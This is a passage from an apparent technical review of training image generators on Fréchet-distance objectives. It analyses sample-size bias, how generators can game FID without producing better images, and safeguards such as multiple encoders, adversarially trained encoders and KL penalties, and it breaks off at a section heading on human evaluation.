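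A queue ten times as long has about a tenth of the sample-size bias, but its statistics lag ten times as far behind the generator. The best length also depends on how fast the generator changes. A higher learning rate makes the same lag more harmful, and a larger batch fills the same queue in fewer updates. Yang and colleagues varied neither learning rate nor batch size in these tests, so 50,000 images is not a general recommendation.

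Average age cannot explain all of Yang and colleagues' results. The queue of 500,000 performed badly with an average age of 244 updates, while the moving average with $\beta=0.999$ had the lowest FID of all with an average age of 999 updates. The latest 100 updates supply about 20% of that queue but only 10% of that moving average, so the queue is the more up to date of the two, although Yang and colleagues say that moving averages are more up to date because they favour recent images.

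The way old images lose influence may matter more. In a simplified model with one feature, each update corrects the generator's mean by a small fraction $\eta$ of the stored error. With a moving average, the generator may overshoot, but the swings always die out. With a queue, the swings grow once the queue spans more than about $4.9/\eta$ updates. Corrections amplify a swing when the average lags it by more than a quarter of a cycle, which can happen with a queue but not with a moving average.

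This could explain why the long queue failed, but Yang and colleagues did not measure such swings, and the value of $\eta$ in their runs is unknown. Their learning rate also declined during training, so Inception features might have settled again by the end, while changes that Inception does not detect remained.

A very slow moving average also takes a long time to replace its initial statistics, which come from 50,000 images by the original generator. With $\beta=0.9999$, these images still have half of the total weight after about 6,900 updates, or 11% of the run. During that time, the effective sample size is also far below the 20 million in the table.

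### The size of the reference set in subset replacement

Li and colleagues regenerated their whole reference set every 10 updates, so no image was more than 10 updates old. They tested sets of 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 images and compared the FID-50K after 250 updates. The FID was better with 5,000 images than with 2,500. With 7,500, training was unstable and the final FID was worse than with either smaller set. With 10,000, the FID was good again.

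They explain the trend as a trade-off. Small sets represent the generator poorly, while in very large sets the 50 replaced images are too small a share of the total, so the reward becomes noisy. The claim about small sets agrees with the isotropic calculation, in which the best-scoring standard deviation rises from 0.88 with 2,500 images to 0.95 with 5,000. The shift is about twice as large if the real images also come from a sample of the same size, as in this method.

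The second half is less convincing. As the set grows, the useful effect of the new images and the noise from the removed ones shrink by the same factor, to first order, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards restores the scale. The calculation predicts steady improvement, to 0.96 with 7,500 images and 0.97 with 10,000. Neither account explains why 7,500 images did worse than both 5,000 and 10,000. The most likely reason is variation between training runs, which could be checked by repeating the runs at each size.

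Li and colleagues also tried replacing 50, 100 or 200 images in a set of 5,000. Replacing 50 gave the best FID after 100 updates. This result is mainly about credit assignment, because every version computed the reward from 5,000 images and so had about the same sample-size bias.

### Learning the statistics with a network

In *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the stored statistics with small neural networks. For each encoder, one network learns to predict the mean of the features and the effect of their covariance on any given vector, for both real and generated images. Training alternates between updating these networks on new images and updating the generator to reduce the differences between their predictions for real and generated images.

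The networks can take a class label or text prompt as input, so the method can compare generated beagles with real ones, which FD-loss cannot do. But each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has only about a thousandth of the images, so the problem of small samples returns. In an accuracy test, the squared error with class labels was about 540 times as large as without them for the predicted means, and about 19 times as large for the covariances.

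The method still scored better than the best FD-loss versions of the same models, with an FDr6 of 1.75 versus 1.89 on pMF-H and 1.79 versus 2.65 on JiT-H. Liu and colleagues also report more robust training than with FD-loss. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of fresher statistics, because the method also adds class information and changes the loss. Its networks can also lag behind the generator by an amount that depends on how quickly they learn.

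## Ways to lower the score without better images

A generator can lower a Fréchet distance without producing better images, even when the statistics are exact and current. Per-image rewards have the same weakness, and Li and colleagues proposed distribution-level rewards partly to fix it.

### Comparisons with per-image rewards

In theory, distribution-level rewards are harder to game in one respect. If a generator draws images $x$ from a distribution $q$, a per-image reward $R$ has the average

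$$\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[R(x)\right]\le\max_x R(x).$$

When a reward scores each image separately, the generator can maximize it by repeating the highest-rated picture for each prompt, so collapse is the best strategy unless something else, such as a KL penalty, prevents it. A Fréchet distance cannot reach zero this way, because a repeated picture has no variance. FIDgrad also gives each image its own reward, but an image that fills a gap in the generated set loses its advantage once the gap closes.

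This argument covers only variety. Both kinds of reward depend on a pretrained network whose errors a generator can exploit.

The ImageReward run, which raised SiT's FID from 8.30 to 34.26 and destroyed the variety of its images, fits the argument. Li and colleagues trained both this run and the FID run until the reward stopped rising, but the comparison favours the FID run in several ways. FID was both that run's reward and the metric used to compare the results. ImageReward requires a text prompt, so they turned each ImageNet class into "an image of" followed by its name. They also set the KL penalty's weight to zero, although the *Flow-GRPO* experiments had shown how much that penalty can limit the damage from a per-image reward.

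The other metrics compare the FID-trained model only with the original SiT. Precision rose from 0.70 to 0.73, while recall fell from 0.75 to 0.73. The small drop in recall means that variety stayed nearly the same and did not collapse.

The run is a weaker test of prolonged optimisation because it doesn't show what would happen if a generator kept lowering the FID it was trained to lower. On 5,000 images made with the 50 generation steps used in training, the FID fell from 20.92 to 13.30 after 250 updates, then rose to 14.15 after 450. The reported FID of 5.77 also comes from update 450, but with 250 generation steps.

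Baran and colleagues made a closer comparison on LlamaGen-L with AR-GRPO, a method that trains autoregressive image generators with per-image rewards. They reproduced AR-GRPO in their own implementation by switching off the leave-one-out reward and a bonus for randomness in the choice of codes. The table combines this comparison with two of their other tests. All the trained versions used the same two per-image rewards, one for matching the class name and one for human preference.

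| Version of LlamaGen-L | Leave-one-out reward | Randomness bonus | KL penalty | FID | Inception Score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 4.64 | 196.78 | 0.63 |
| AR-GRPO | No | No | Yes | 6.37 | 223.95 | 0.56 |
| No randomness bonus | Yes | No | Yes | 4.96 | 228.79 | Not given |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.83 | 215.90 | 0.63 |
| No KL penalty | Yes | Yes | No | 10.14 | 342.91 | Not given |

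The full method's FID is 2.54 points lower than AR-GRPO's. Adding the leave-one-out reward accounts for 1.41 points and adding the randomness bonus for 1.13, although the split could differ if the bonus were added first. The bonus also encourages variety, so the difference in recall (0.63 against 0.56) can't be attributed to the leave-one-out reward alone. The full method also scored higher on two measures of variety within a class (0.53 against 0.49 and 0.73 against 0.72).

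In the last row, without the KL penalty, the FID more than doubled compared with the original model, even though the total reward still included the leave-one-out reward. With the leave-one-out reward alone, training without the penalty lowered the FID to 3.97. A distribution-level reward can therefore avoid collapse when it is the main objective, but adding one to a mixture does not stop the generator from exploiting the other rewards.

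Baran and colleagues also asked people to compare the full method with the original model. With guidance, participants judged the trained model's picture more realistic 117 times and the original's 102 times, with 41 ties. That difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.34$), although the FID had fallen by 17%. Participants did judge the trained model's pictures a better match to real reference images, by 135 to 94. Without guidance, the FID halved from 10.24 to 5.12, and participants judged the trained model's pictures more realistic by 318 to 149. This large fall in FID came with a visible improvement, but the rewards included a model of human preferences, so the FID reward may not have caused it.

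### Blind directions of the encoder

A 256 × 256 colour picture contains 196,608 numbers, which Inception reduces to 2,048 features. Many changes to the picture therefore barely affect its features or the Fréchet distance. Other changes can make the picture worse while moving its features in a direction that lowers the distance.

*AdvFD* demonstrates the second case. The researchers froze the one-step generator pMF-B and learned a single pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower the FID. The pattern is clearly visible as fine-grained noise, yet adding it lowered the FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

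Suppose a feature responds to fine texture and averages 1.0 on real photographs but 0.9 on generated pictures. If adding noise raises the feature by 0.1 in every generated picture, the means match and the difference between them no longer adds to the distance, even though the pictures still lack the fur or grass that raised the feature in the photographs.

The change in FID shows that Inception does respond to the noise, even though the paper calls this a blind direction. Inception's features just don't distinguish this noise from a real improvement.

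Berthet and colleagues altered thousands of copies of a picture, each separately and imperceptibly. *AdvFD* applies the same pattern to every picture, which leaves much less freedom to manipulate the statistics. A generator in training has more freedom than either attack suggests, because pMF-B has 118 million weights and can vary its errors from picture to picture.

*AdvFD* also found Fréchet hacking in an ordinary training run. The researchers trained JiT-B with FD-loss on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 updates, the model's Fréchet distance ratio fell by 29.4% on Inception but rose by 8.5% on CLIP, a held-out encoder.

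Both checkpoints produce an image in one pass, so the switch from many steps to one does not explain the difference. The evidence is limited to one run and one held-out encoder, and a higher CLIP ratio doesn't prove that people would like the later pictures less. But the run does show that the trained score can keep improving after the score on the held-out encoder has stopped improving.

### Over-optimising Inception scores

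In a stress test, Yang and colleagues deliberately pushed the training of pMF-B too far, using Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, and a learning rate 100 times their default. The table compares the result with their normal FID training and with real photographs.

| Images | FID | Inception Score | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232.2 | 1.00 |
| Original pMF-B | 3.31 | 254.6 | 13.70 |
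| Normal FD-loss on Inception | 0.81 | 294.5 | 10.81 |
| Stress test | 2.09 | 660 | 50.66 |

The stress-test pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts. The model that produced them still scored better than the original on FID and Inception Score, and only FDr6 showed the damage.

The Inception Score of 660 is a warning sign that the stress-test pictures are unlike real photographs. If pictures are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the highest possible score is 1,000, and dividing 1,000 by the score gives the effective number of classes the classifier is undecided between. This number is about 4.3 for the photographs and 1.5 for the stress-test pictures. Real photographs often contain several objects or an unclear one, which leaves the classifier less certain.

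The test changed both the objective and the learning rate, so it cannot show which did more harm. Yang and colleagues report that they repeatedly saw similar results in early experiments, with poor pictures despite FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and Inception Scores between 500 and 900. They connect these failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

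Normal training can produce a milder version of this problem. According to Yang and colleagues, the model with an FID of 0.81 looks better than the original pMF-B, but not necessarily better than other generators with FIDs between 1.0 and 1.5. One of those generators, REPA-E, has an FID of 1.17 and an FDr6 of only 3.04.

More training does not always lead to hacking, however. *AdvFD* extended an FD-loss run on JiT-B that used SigLIP, Inception and MAE features. The FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71 and FDr6 from 5.53 to 7.70, but the average ratio on the three held-out encoders barely changed, from 8.45 to 8.63. These averages imply that the ratio on the three encoders used in training rose from about 2.6 to 6.8, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in FDr6. The cause is unclear, but if the generator had been hacking its objective, it should have scored well on those three encoders.

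### Matching two moments with the wrong distribution

The earlier examples of a wrong distribution with a Fréchet distance of zero had only one or two features, but the same can happen with 2,048. Suppose the real features are independent, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of a generator's pictures are copies of one image whose features are all 0. The features of the other half are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2. Every generated feature then has mean 0 and variance

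$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 2=1,$$

and no two features are correlated. Both moments match, so the distance is zero.

The two distributions hardly overlap. The length of a real feature vector is about $\sqrt{2{,}048}\approx 45$ and rarely differs from that by more than 2. Half of the generated pictures are identical, with feature vectors of length 0, and the other half are too extreme, with vectors of length about 64.

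Training on the Fréchet distance cannot correct this generator. The means and covariances are equal, so the matrix $B$ in the FIDgrad formula is the identity and every image gets a reward of zero. FD-loss has zero gradient for the same reason. The Kernel Inception Distance is also zero, because the third moments match too. An MMD with a Gaussian kernel would detect the difference.

The formula allows the distribution in this example, but the encoder may not be able to produce it. Inception features are never negative, and there may be no image that produces a given extreme combination of them. A zero gradient also means only that training does not lead away from such a distribution, not that it leads towards one.

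Measurements on trained generators suggest that matching only the first two moments of the features has played a small part so far. When subset replacement lowered SiT's FID by 30%, Li and colleagues found that two other metrics computed on Inception features also fell. The Kernel Inception Distance fell by 53%, from 0.0043 to 0.0020, and an MMD with a Gaussian kernel fell by 48%, from 0.0029 to 0.0015. If the generator had only matched the first two moments, the Gaussian-kernel score should have improved much less. For pMF-B trained with FD-loss on Inception, precision and recall, which depend on distances between individual images, both ended within 0.01 of the values for real photographs.

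The two-headed dogs in Mathiasen and Hvilshøj's early experiments may be a real example.

### Copying the training images

A generator that returned 50,000 random photographs from its training set would have an FID of about 0.6, all of it sampling error. New photographs from the validation set score worse, at 1.68. The copies would be realistic and varied, but none would be new.

Changing the encoder does not help, because copies have this advantage in every feature space. Their FDr6 should therefore be below 1, which is better than that of new photographs. They would also do well on precision and recall, and people judging realism would have no reason to reject them.

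Stein and colleagues found that existing generators memorised images from small, simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, but not necessarily from ImageNet. They also found that existing metrics did not properly detect memorisation, because none could distinguish it from other faults, such as poor fit to the data or reduced variety.

Training on a Fréchet distance gives a generator little direct help in copying real photographs. The reward or loss uses only the mean and covariance of the real features, which don't identify individual photographs in a collection of more than a million. Copying is one of many ways to match these statistics, and it is most likely if the generator had memorised images before this stage of training.

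A small reference collection, for example in medicine, could be riskier. The feature covariance of 500 scans has rank at most 499, so a generator can match it exactly only if its features vary in no directions beyond those of the scans. This penalises variety that the collection happens to lack, though it does not force the generator to copy the scans.

### Gains in the trained and held-out spaces

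If training improves the images, distances should also fall when measured with encoders that training did not use. The table shows this comparison for three methods trained only on Inception features. FDr-5 is the average Fréchet distance ratio over the other five encoders in FDr6. For FD-loss, it is calculated from the separate ratios that Yang and colleagues report.

| Method and generator | FID (trained) | Change | Held-out score | Change |
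|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset replacement, SiT | 8.30 → 5.77 | −30% | DINOv2 distance: 230.39 → 164.88 | −28% |
| FIDgrad, MAR-B | 4.09 → 2.78 | −32% | FDr-5: 13.69 → 13.28 | −3% |
| FD-loss, pMF-B | 3.31 → 0.81 | −76% | FDr-5: 16.04 → 12.88 | −20% |
| FD-loss, pMF-B | 3.31 → 0.81 | −76% | DINOv2 distance: 143.69 → 106.67 | −26% |

Subset replacement looks best, but its held-out score comes from a single encoder, and reductions vary widely between encoders. For pMF-B, FD-loss lowered the ratio by 38% on MAE, 35% on ConvNeXt and 26% on DINOv2, but by only 16% on SigLIP2 and 10% on CLIP. SigLIP2 and CLIP have the largest ratios, so they contribute most to FDr-5. The 28% for subset replacement is therefore comparable with FD-loss's 26% on DINOv2, but not with the 3% for FIDgrad.

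A gap between the two columns does not prove hacking. Encoders respond to different aspects of an image, so training on one encoder will first correct what it detects best. FD-loss on pMF-B does not count as Fréchet hacking, because all five held-out ratios fell. The held-out gains were bigger on larger one-step generators, with FDr-5 falling by 28% for pMF-H and iMF-XL and by 31% for pMF-L.

Sample-size bias does not explain the gap either. If it adds about 0.63 points to each FID, as Chen and colleagues measured on other ImageNet generators, removing it would raise pMF-B's improvement from 76% to about 93%. The held-out distances would change less because they are much larger relative to their bias, so the correction would widen the gap.

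The FIDgrad result is the closest to a stall. As a control, Erbach and colleagues had MAR-B erase and refill 32 randomly chosen patches, with no training. This lowered FID by 7%, to 3.80, and FDr-5 by 6%, to 12.82. The trained ordering without refilling had a better FID, 2.78, but a worse FDr-5, 13.28. The untrained change improved both scores about equally, while training on FIDgrad improved mainly the score it used as a reward.

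Erbach and colleagues reasonably argue that the held-out gains make over-optimisation unlikely to explain all of the improvement, but most of the fall in FID seems specific to Inception. They did not change the generator's weights, so adversarial noise is an unlikely explanation. The second network may instead select pictures that MAR-B can already make and whose Inception statistics help lower FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had produced a similar pattern by selecting among StyleGAN2's faces.

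The leave-one-out results are harder to place in the table. When LlamaGen-L was trained with all its rewards, its FID fell by 17% and its distance on CLIP features fell by 9%, from 4.16 to 3.80. But one of the per-image rewards also used CLIP, so CLIP was not a held-out encoder in that run.

### The one-step JiT models

FD-loss on JiT-L seems to be the clearest case of hacking, but that judgment depends on the starting point used for comparison. The original model takes 50 steps to generate an image, while the trained one takes a single step.

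| JiT-L | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps | 2.59 | 3.49 | 6.10 | 8.07 | 19.37 | 25.82 | 12.57 |
| Original, 1 step | 291.59 | 142.28 | 151.86 | 322.61 | 327.20 | 170.71 | 222.93 |
| FD-loss on Inception, 1 step | 0.77 | 2.57 | 7.34 | 15.28 | 26.22 | 25.29 | 15.34 |

After training, the one-step model's FID was 70% lower than that of the 50-step original, but its FDr-5 was 22% higher. Training began from the original model used for one step, and relative to that starting point every score improved greatly, with FDr-5 falling by 93%. The comparison with the 50-step original combines the effect of the loss with the effect of taking 49 fewer steps, so it cannot count as a simple case of hacking.

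Generating in one step does not necessarily make the held-out scores poor, though. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features, its one-step ratio was 3.06 on DINOv2, half that of the 50-step original, and 11.30 on CLIP. Neither DINOv2 nor CLIP was used in the training. The model could therefore do much better in one step than it did when trained on the FID alone. The comparison within the JiT-B run is still the better evidence of hacking, because the number of steps stays the same.

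### Which failures more images would fix

All four of these methods would still work with a larger sample. If the FID of pMF-B contains about 0.6 of bias both with and without the learned noise, removing that bias would give about 1.9 with the noise and 2.7 without it, so the noisy pictures would still score better. The stress-test model would also still have a better FID than the original pMF-B.

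For the other two routes, more images would lower the score. In the constructed example, half of the pictures are identical and add almost no information about the covariance, so a random sample of 50,000 has about the same bias as 25,000 pictures from a perfect generator. It would score about 42, compared with 21 for 50,000 pictures from the perfect generator, and both scores approach zero as the sample grows. The score of copied training images would also fall from about 0.6 towards zero.

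Other failures come from sampling, such as the bias towards too little variety in small samples, and pMF-B getting worse when FD-loss used single batches. Baran and colleagues found a much smaller effect with their diagonal distance. Single-batch statistics gave a final FID of 4.06 and recall of 0.62, compared with 3.83 and 0.63 with the moving average.

Recomputing the trained score on a much larger sample can expose such a failure, as it did for one of Bai and colleagues' music models.

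## Safeguards against gaming, and how far they work

Inception-based scores did not detect the damage in the stress test, but scores from encoders outside the training loss did. An obvious remedy is to train on several encoders at once, so that a change is rewarded only if it scores well on all of them.

### Training on several encoders

Yang and colleagues add the encoders' normalised FD-losses with equal weights, so the sum depends on the relative change in each distance. The learned noise pattern lowered pMF-B's FID by 23%. If the loss included two more encoders, a 14% rise in each of their distances would cancel that gain. The constant 0.01 in each denominator gives slightly more weight to encoders with large raw distances. On MAE, where real validation photographs score only 0.04, a generator with that distance gets 80% of the normal gradient.

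The table shows pMF-B after 50 epochs on different encoders. None of the runs trained on CLIP, so the last column is the fairest comparison.

| Encoders in the loss | FID | FDr6 | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
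| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 5.95 | 13.75 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception alone lowered the ratio on CLIP, which was not in the loss, by 10%, while training on the mixture of three encoders lowered it by 58%. Part of that larger fall could reflect CLIP's similarity to SigLIP2, which was in the mixture, because both learned from images with text. But the mixture also lowered the ratio by 54% on DINOv2 and 56% on ConvNeXt, which were not in the loss either. The average ratio on the three encoders in the loss fell by 79%, so much of the improvement carried over to other feature spaces.

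Adding an encoder does not always help. Training on SigLIP2 and Inception together gave a worse CLIP ratio than training on SigLIP2 alone. A worse score on an encoder not used in training also does not always mean worse pictures. Training on SigLIP2 alone more than doubled the FID, but Yang and colleagues found that models trained on the newer encoders produced objects with better structure than the model with an FID of 0.81.

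The encoders used as training rewards also stop being informative about image quality. Training with the mixture lowered pMF-H's MAE ratio from 6.25 to 0.35, meaning that its images were closer to the training set in MAE's features than real validation photographs are. However, its CLIP ratio was still 5.77, and people still preferred the photographs.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining per-image rewards in an ensemble reduces hacking but can't fully prevent it. Models still learned to produce unrealistic artefacts that scored well.

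### Describing the features with several Gaussians

The other weakness of the Fréchet distance is that it compares only means and covariances, and using more encoders does not fix this. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture. Its method, MGFlow, fits several Gaussians to the real features, each with its own mean, covariance and share of the images. It divides every generated batch among them in the same shares. One version then sums the Fréchet distances within the parts, weighted by share.

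In an earlier example, half of the real values were −1 and half were +1, yet a bell curve of generated values had a Fréchet distance of zero. If the method represents the real values with one narrow Gaussian at −1 and another at +1, it compares the lower half of the bell curve with the first and the upper half with the second, which gives a distance of about 0.40.

In short runs on pMF-B with Inception features, FDr6 ended at 11.33 with four Gaussians and 13.05 with one. The fixed shares can make a large difference. When another version of MGFlow, which uses a KL divergence instead of the Fréchet distance, converted JiT-B to one-step generation, FDr6 was 23.27 with fixed shares and matched pairs of Gaussians, but 173.56 when each image was assigned to the Gaussians that fitted it best. The mixture still cannot correct faults that the encoder does not detect.

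### An encoder that changes during training

*AdvFD* blames Fréchet hacking on encoders that never change, because a generator has thousands of updates in which to exploit a fixed weakness. It keeps the loss on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features and adds a trainable copy of Inception. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze all the encoders and update the generator to lower the three fixed distances plus a small multiple of the distance on the trainable encoder.
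2. Freeze the generator and update the trainable encoder to increase its distance between real and generated images.

The second step happens after every other generator update, with a very low learning rate. If the generator has matched one set of features without improving its images, the encoder can learn other features that still differ between real and generated images. The encoder could also detect differences beyond the first two moments. In the example with −1 and +1, an encoder that learned to output the square of the feature would give 1 for every real image and a wide range of values for the generated ones.

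The encoder could also increase the distance without finding any new difference. Multiplying every feature by $k$ multiplies the Fréchet distance by $k^2$. To prevent this, *AdvFD* whitens the features, using the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that the current encoder gives for real images:

$$\bar\psi(x)=\left(\psi(x)-\mu\right)\left(\Sigma+\epsilon I\right)^{-1/2},\qquad \epsilon=0.001 .$$

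Whitened real features have mean 0 and a variance of about 1 in every direction. Suppose a real feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the generated mean is off by 1. If the encoder multiplies the feature by 10, the raw squared difference rises from 1 to 100. With whitening, the difference is half a standard deviation both before and after the scaling, so its square stays at 0.25. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the inverse from becoming extremely large in directions where real images barely vary.

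Unlike FD-loss, this method needs a steady supply of real images during training. Its trainable encoder keeps changing, so training must keep updating the mean and covariance of the real images' features.

On JiT-L, *AdvFD* lowered the average ratio on the three held-out encoders (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP) to 3.20, from 5.46 with ordinary FD-loss on the same mixture. The ratio fell by 29% on JiT-B and 34% on JiT-H, but by only 6% on pMF-L and 7% on pMF-H. The JiT models have to switch from many steps to one, and FD-loss had left them with higher held-out ratios than pMF models of the same size. Real photographs score 1, and the best model still scores 2.50.

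The next table compares variants on JiT-B. PatchGAN adds a discriminator that scores small image patches. DMD (distribution matching distillation) adds guidance from a diffusion model and a learned critic.

| Training of JiT-B | FID | FDr6 | Held-out ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss on the mixture | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| With PatchGAN | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| With DMD | 1.77 | 5.90 | 6.75 |
| With an extra frozen Inception | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
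| *AdvFD* without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| *AdvFD*, whitening only the fixed encoders | 13.49 | 28.32 | 21.66 |
| *AdvFD* | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

Without whitening, the trainable encoder's features grew by several orders of magnitude and image quality collapsed. The comparison with a frozen Inception encoder shows that the benefit comes from training the encoder rather than from adding a fourth one. DMD lowered the held-out ratio by 20%, a larger improvement than the paper's description of "limited gains" suggests, although FID got worse.

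The starting network also mattered. A randomly initialised Inception gave a held-out ratio of 7.63, and pretrained SigLIP and MAE gave about 7.4. SigLIP and MAE used a lighter form of fine-tuning, so the comparison with Inception is not quite even. The evidence for *AdvFD* consists only of automatic scores and sample pictures of ImageNet classes, and includes no human comparison.

Per-image rewards can adapt in the same way. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and compared its scores with those of reference pictures from a stronger generator. Whenever the trained model's pictures scored higher on average, they treated this as a sign of hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore to distinguish the two sets. The model's final PickScore was 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO, but judges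 preferred the quality of its pictures 70% of the time.

With a KL penalty instead, the PickScore rose only from the original model's 21.70 to 21.84. Some bias remained after the retraining. Judges rated the pictures higher than the original model's on aesthetics but somewhat lower on quality. The only other thing they rated was agreement with the prompt, so the study provides little evidence about variety, which a reward for single images still does not protect.

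### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty does not improve the reward, but by keeping the generator near its starting point it limits how much training can exploit the reward's errors. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, show how this works for two images $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $q$ give the original model's probabilities and $p$ those of the best possible trained model. If $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, then

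$$\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}=\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)}\;e^{(R(x_1)-R(x_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two images, and the reward wrongly rates the first 0.5 higher than the second. The trained model then produces the first image 1.6 times as often as the second with $\beta=1$, and 148 times as often with $\beta=0.1$. The penalty reduces the effect of correct and incorrect reward differences alike, so a strong penalty also limits real improvement.

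Baran and colleagues tested several weights on LlamaGen-L, whose original FID is 4.64 and Inception Score 196.78.

| Rewards | KL weight | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out and two per-image rewards | 3 | 3.83 | 215.90 |
| Leave-one-out and two per-image rewards | 2 | 4.86 | 237.52 |
| Leave-one-out and two per-image rewards | 1 | 5.83 | 273.69 |
| Leave-one-out and two per-image rewards | 0 | 10.14 | 342.91 |
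| Leave-one-out only | 3 | 4.07 | 183.91 |
| Leave-one-out only | 0 | 3.97 | 188.08 |

With all three rewards combined, only the strongest penalty that Baran and colleagues list, a weight of 3, gave a better FID than the original model, so the best weight may be higher. With the leave-one-out reward alone, the penalty made little difference, and they suggest that a distribution-level reward may act as a regulariser.

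That explanation is plausible for variety, but the leave-one-out runs don't show whether a KL penalty prevents Fréchet hacking. Both scores in the table and the reward use Inception, so a generator that was exploiting Inception would also get a good FID without the penalty. Repeating the two runs with a held-out encoder would show whether the penalty prevents this.

Their entropy bonus protects variety more directly. LlamaGen-L chooses one of 16,384 codes at each position, and the bonus rewards it for spreading probability over many codes, which raises the entropy. The target entropy is 10% above the original model's. If the entropy, measured as a share of its maximum, falls 0.05 below the target, the weight of the bonus rises by 16%. If the entropy is too high, the weight falls.

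A weak version of the bonus gave an FID of 4.89, hardly better than no bonus. Recall was 0.63 with the full version, compared with 0.61 when the weight was constant or followed a fixed schedule. Random codes do not guarantee varied pictures, because a generator could draw the same dog in every picture and vary only the texture of the grass.

He and colleagues apply the KL penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. They rank each image against the rest of its batch under the reward used for training and under two other reward models. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% and 30% on the others, an average of 35%, gets an uncertainty of 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. In their experiments, penalising roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty was enough to prevent reward hacking. They also periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the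 generator so that an outdated reference does not hold back training, but the generator can then drift further from where it began.

For diffusion and flow models, the usual KL penalty has another flaw. It compares the steps of the new and old models, although two models can take different steps and still produce the same distribution of pictures. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, keep a penalty of this kind and add a second reward that depends on the finished pictures:

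$$r_{\text{eff}}(x)=r(x)+\lambda\, r_{\mathcal R}(x).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, and $r_{\mathcal R}$ is the image's marginal effect on a distribution-level score, as in FIDgrad. The score can be a measure of variety, or the Fréchet distance or MMD between the generator's pictures and the original model's. As the generator makes a kind of picture more often than the original model did, $r_{\mathcal R}$ falls for that kind, whereas a fixed reward stays the same.

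In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this method increased variety by up to 29% and reduced drift from the original model by up to 12%, at the same task reward as the KL-regularised baselines. The MMD version, which needs no encoder, took 7% more training time than the baseline. The Fréchet distance here guards against the gaming of another reward. It also preserves the original model's faults, because that model's pictures are the target.

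### Diversity measures that training does not use

A measure of variety can be gamed like any other score. Training on the Vendi score, for example, produced distorted music. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* rewards variety during training using DreamSim, a model of how similar two pictures look to people, so it evaluates variety with three other measures, including recall and the Vendi score.

Such checks can also detect a loss that occurs while the distance improves. For the smaller LlamaGen-B, Baran and colleagues' training lowered the Fréchet distance on CLIP features from 6.00 to 5.12, but recall on the same features fell from 0.26 to 0.22, and recall on Inception features also fell. Yang and colleagues found that recall instead rose from 0.52 to 0.64 for pMF-B trained on the mixture of three encoders. Real photographs have a recall of 0.66.

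### When a held-out encoder stops being held out

An encoder can influence which model is published without supplying a gradient. If researchers train ten models and publish the one with the best CLIP ratio, they have optimised that ratio, although much more weakly than using it as a loss would. If the ten models are equally good and their ratios vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best one will look about 0.3 better than it really is, on average. Selection also favours any model that happens to exploit a weakness of CLIP.

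Yang and colleagues chose their mixture after comparing it with other combinations on pMF-B, where they could see both the CLIP ratio and FDr6. Results on other generators are therefore better evidence of its effect. The mixture lowered the CLIP ratio from 17.14 to 6.54 on iMF-XL and from 20.40 to 10.37 on JiT-H.

*AdvFD* lists seven combinations of starting encoder and loss weight for JiT-B, and its final choice has the best held-out ratio, 6.03. The other six ratios are no higher than 7.63, still below the 8.45 of ordinary FD-loss, so selection can account for only part of the gain.

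The pressure to game a metric grows when a whole field competes on it. Yang and colleagues introduced FDr6 in April 2026 and reached 1.89 with pMF-H. *AdvFD* lowered this to 1.74, and in September Zhang, Shi and colleagues reached 1.45. Three of the six encoders in FDr6 are also in the training loss of all three methods.

Most of the remaining score comes from a single network, CLIP, which contributes 51% of FDr6 for Yang and colleagues' pMF-H and 65% for their JiT-H. The easiest way to improve FDr6 is now to lower the distance on CLIP. Methods that do this will score better even if their images don't improve, so CLIP is gradually becoming less useful as an independent check. Researchers could use one group of encoders for training, another for choosing settings, and a third only once, for the final result.

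An encoder left out of the generator's training may still share the blind spots of those used in it. All six networks in FDr6 reduce a picture to a single vector of at most 2,048 numbers, which a small local fault may barely change. Several were also trained on similar photographs. Yang and colleagues believe that some faults in generated pictures go undetected by every network they tested. They ran their human study partly to check whether FDr6 was just a broader score that a generator could still game.

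### Asking people

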